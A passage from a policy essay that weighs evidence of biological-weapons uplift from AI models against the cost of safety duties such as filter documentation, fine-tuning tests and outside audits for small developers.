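Others doubt that biological risk from today's models justifies new duties. Guerra's view that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds supports them, as does the laboratory trial with novices. By their reasoning, making a university group pay for audits would burden useful research to prevent a harm its model can't cause.

The evidence of risk is strongest for knowledge and planning. The Counterfactual cites a finding that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory protocols. It also cites an Anthropic trial in which people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. Both models were closed, but open models have since reached or passed o3 on general measures. The two results don't show that anyone could build a weapon, and few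 small developers train models this capable.

RAND argues against waiting for proof of danger, because some safeguards take years to build and the proof may come too late to prepare. That is a good reason to fund filters and tests now. It doesn't mean every small developer should have to pay for them, because public institutes and large companies can do most of the preparation.

Whether a requirement is justified depends as much on its burden as on the risk. A small developer can write a page describing its filter in a few hours, and a fine-tuning test on a 7-billion-parameter model may cost less than $100 in computing if suitable data is available. Even a modest risk could justify requiring these. Requiring an outside audit, or preventing a group from publishing its weights at all, needs evidence that the particular model could give someone real help after tampering.
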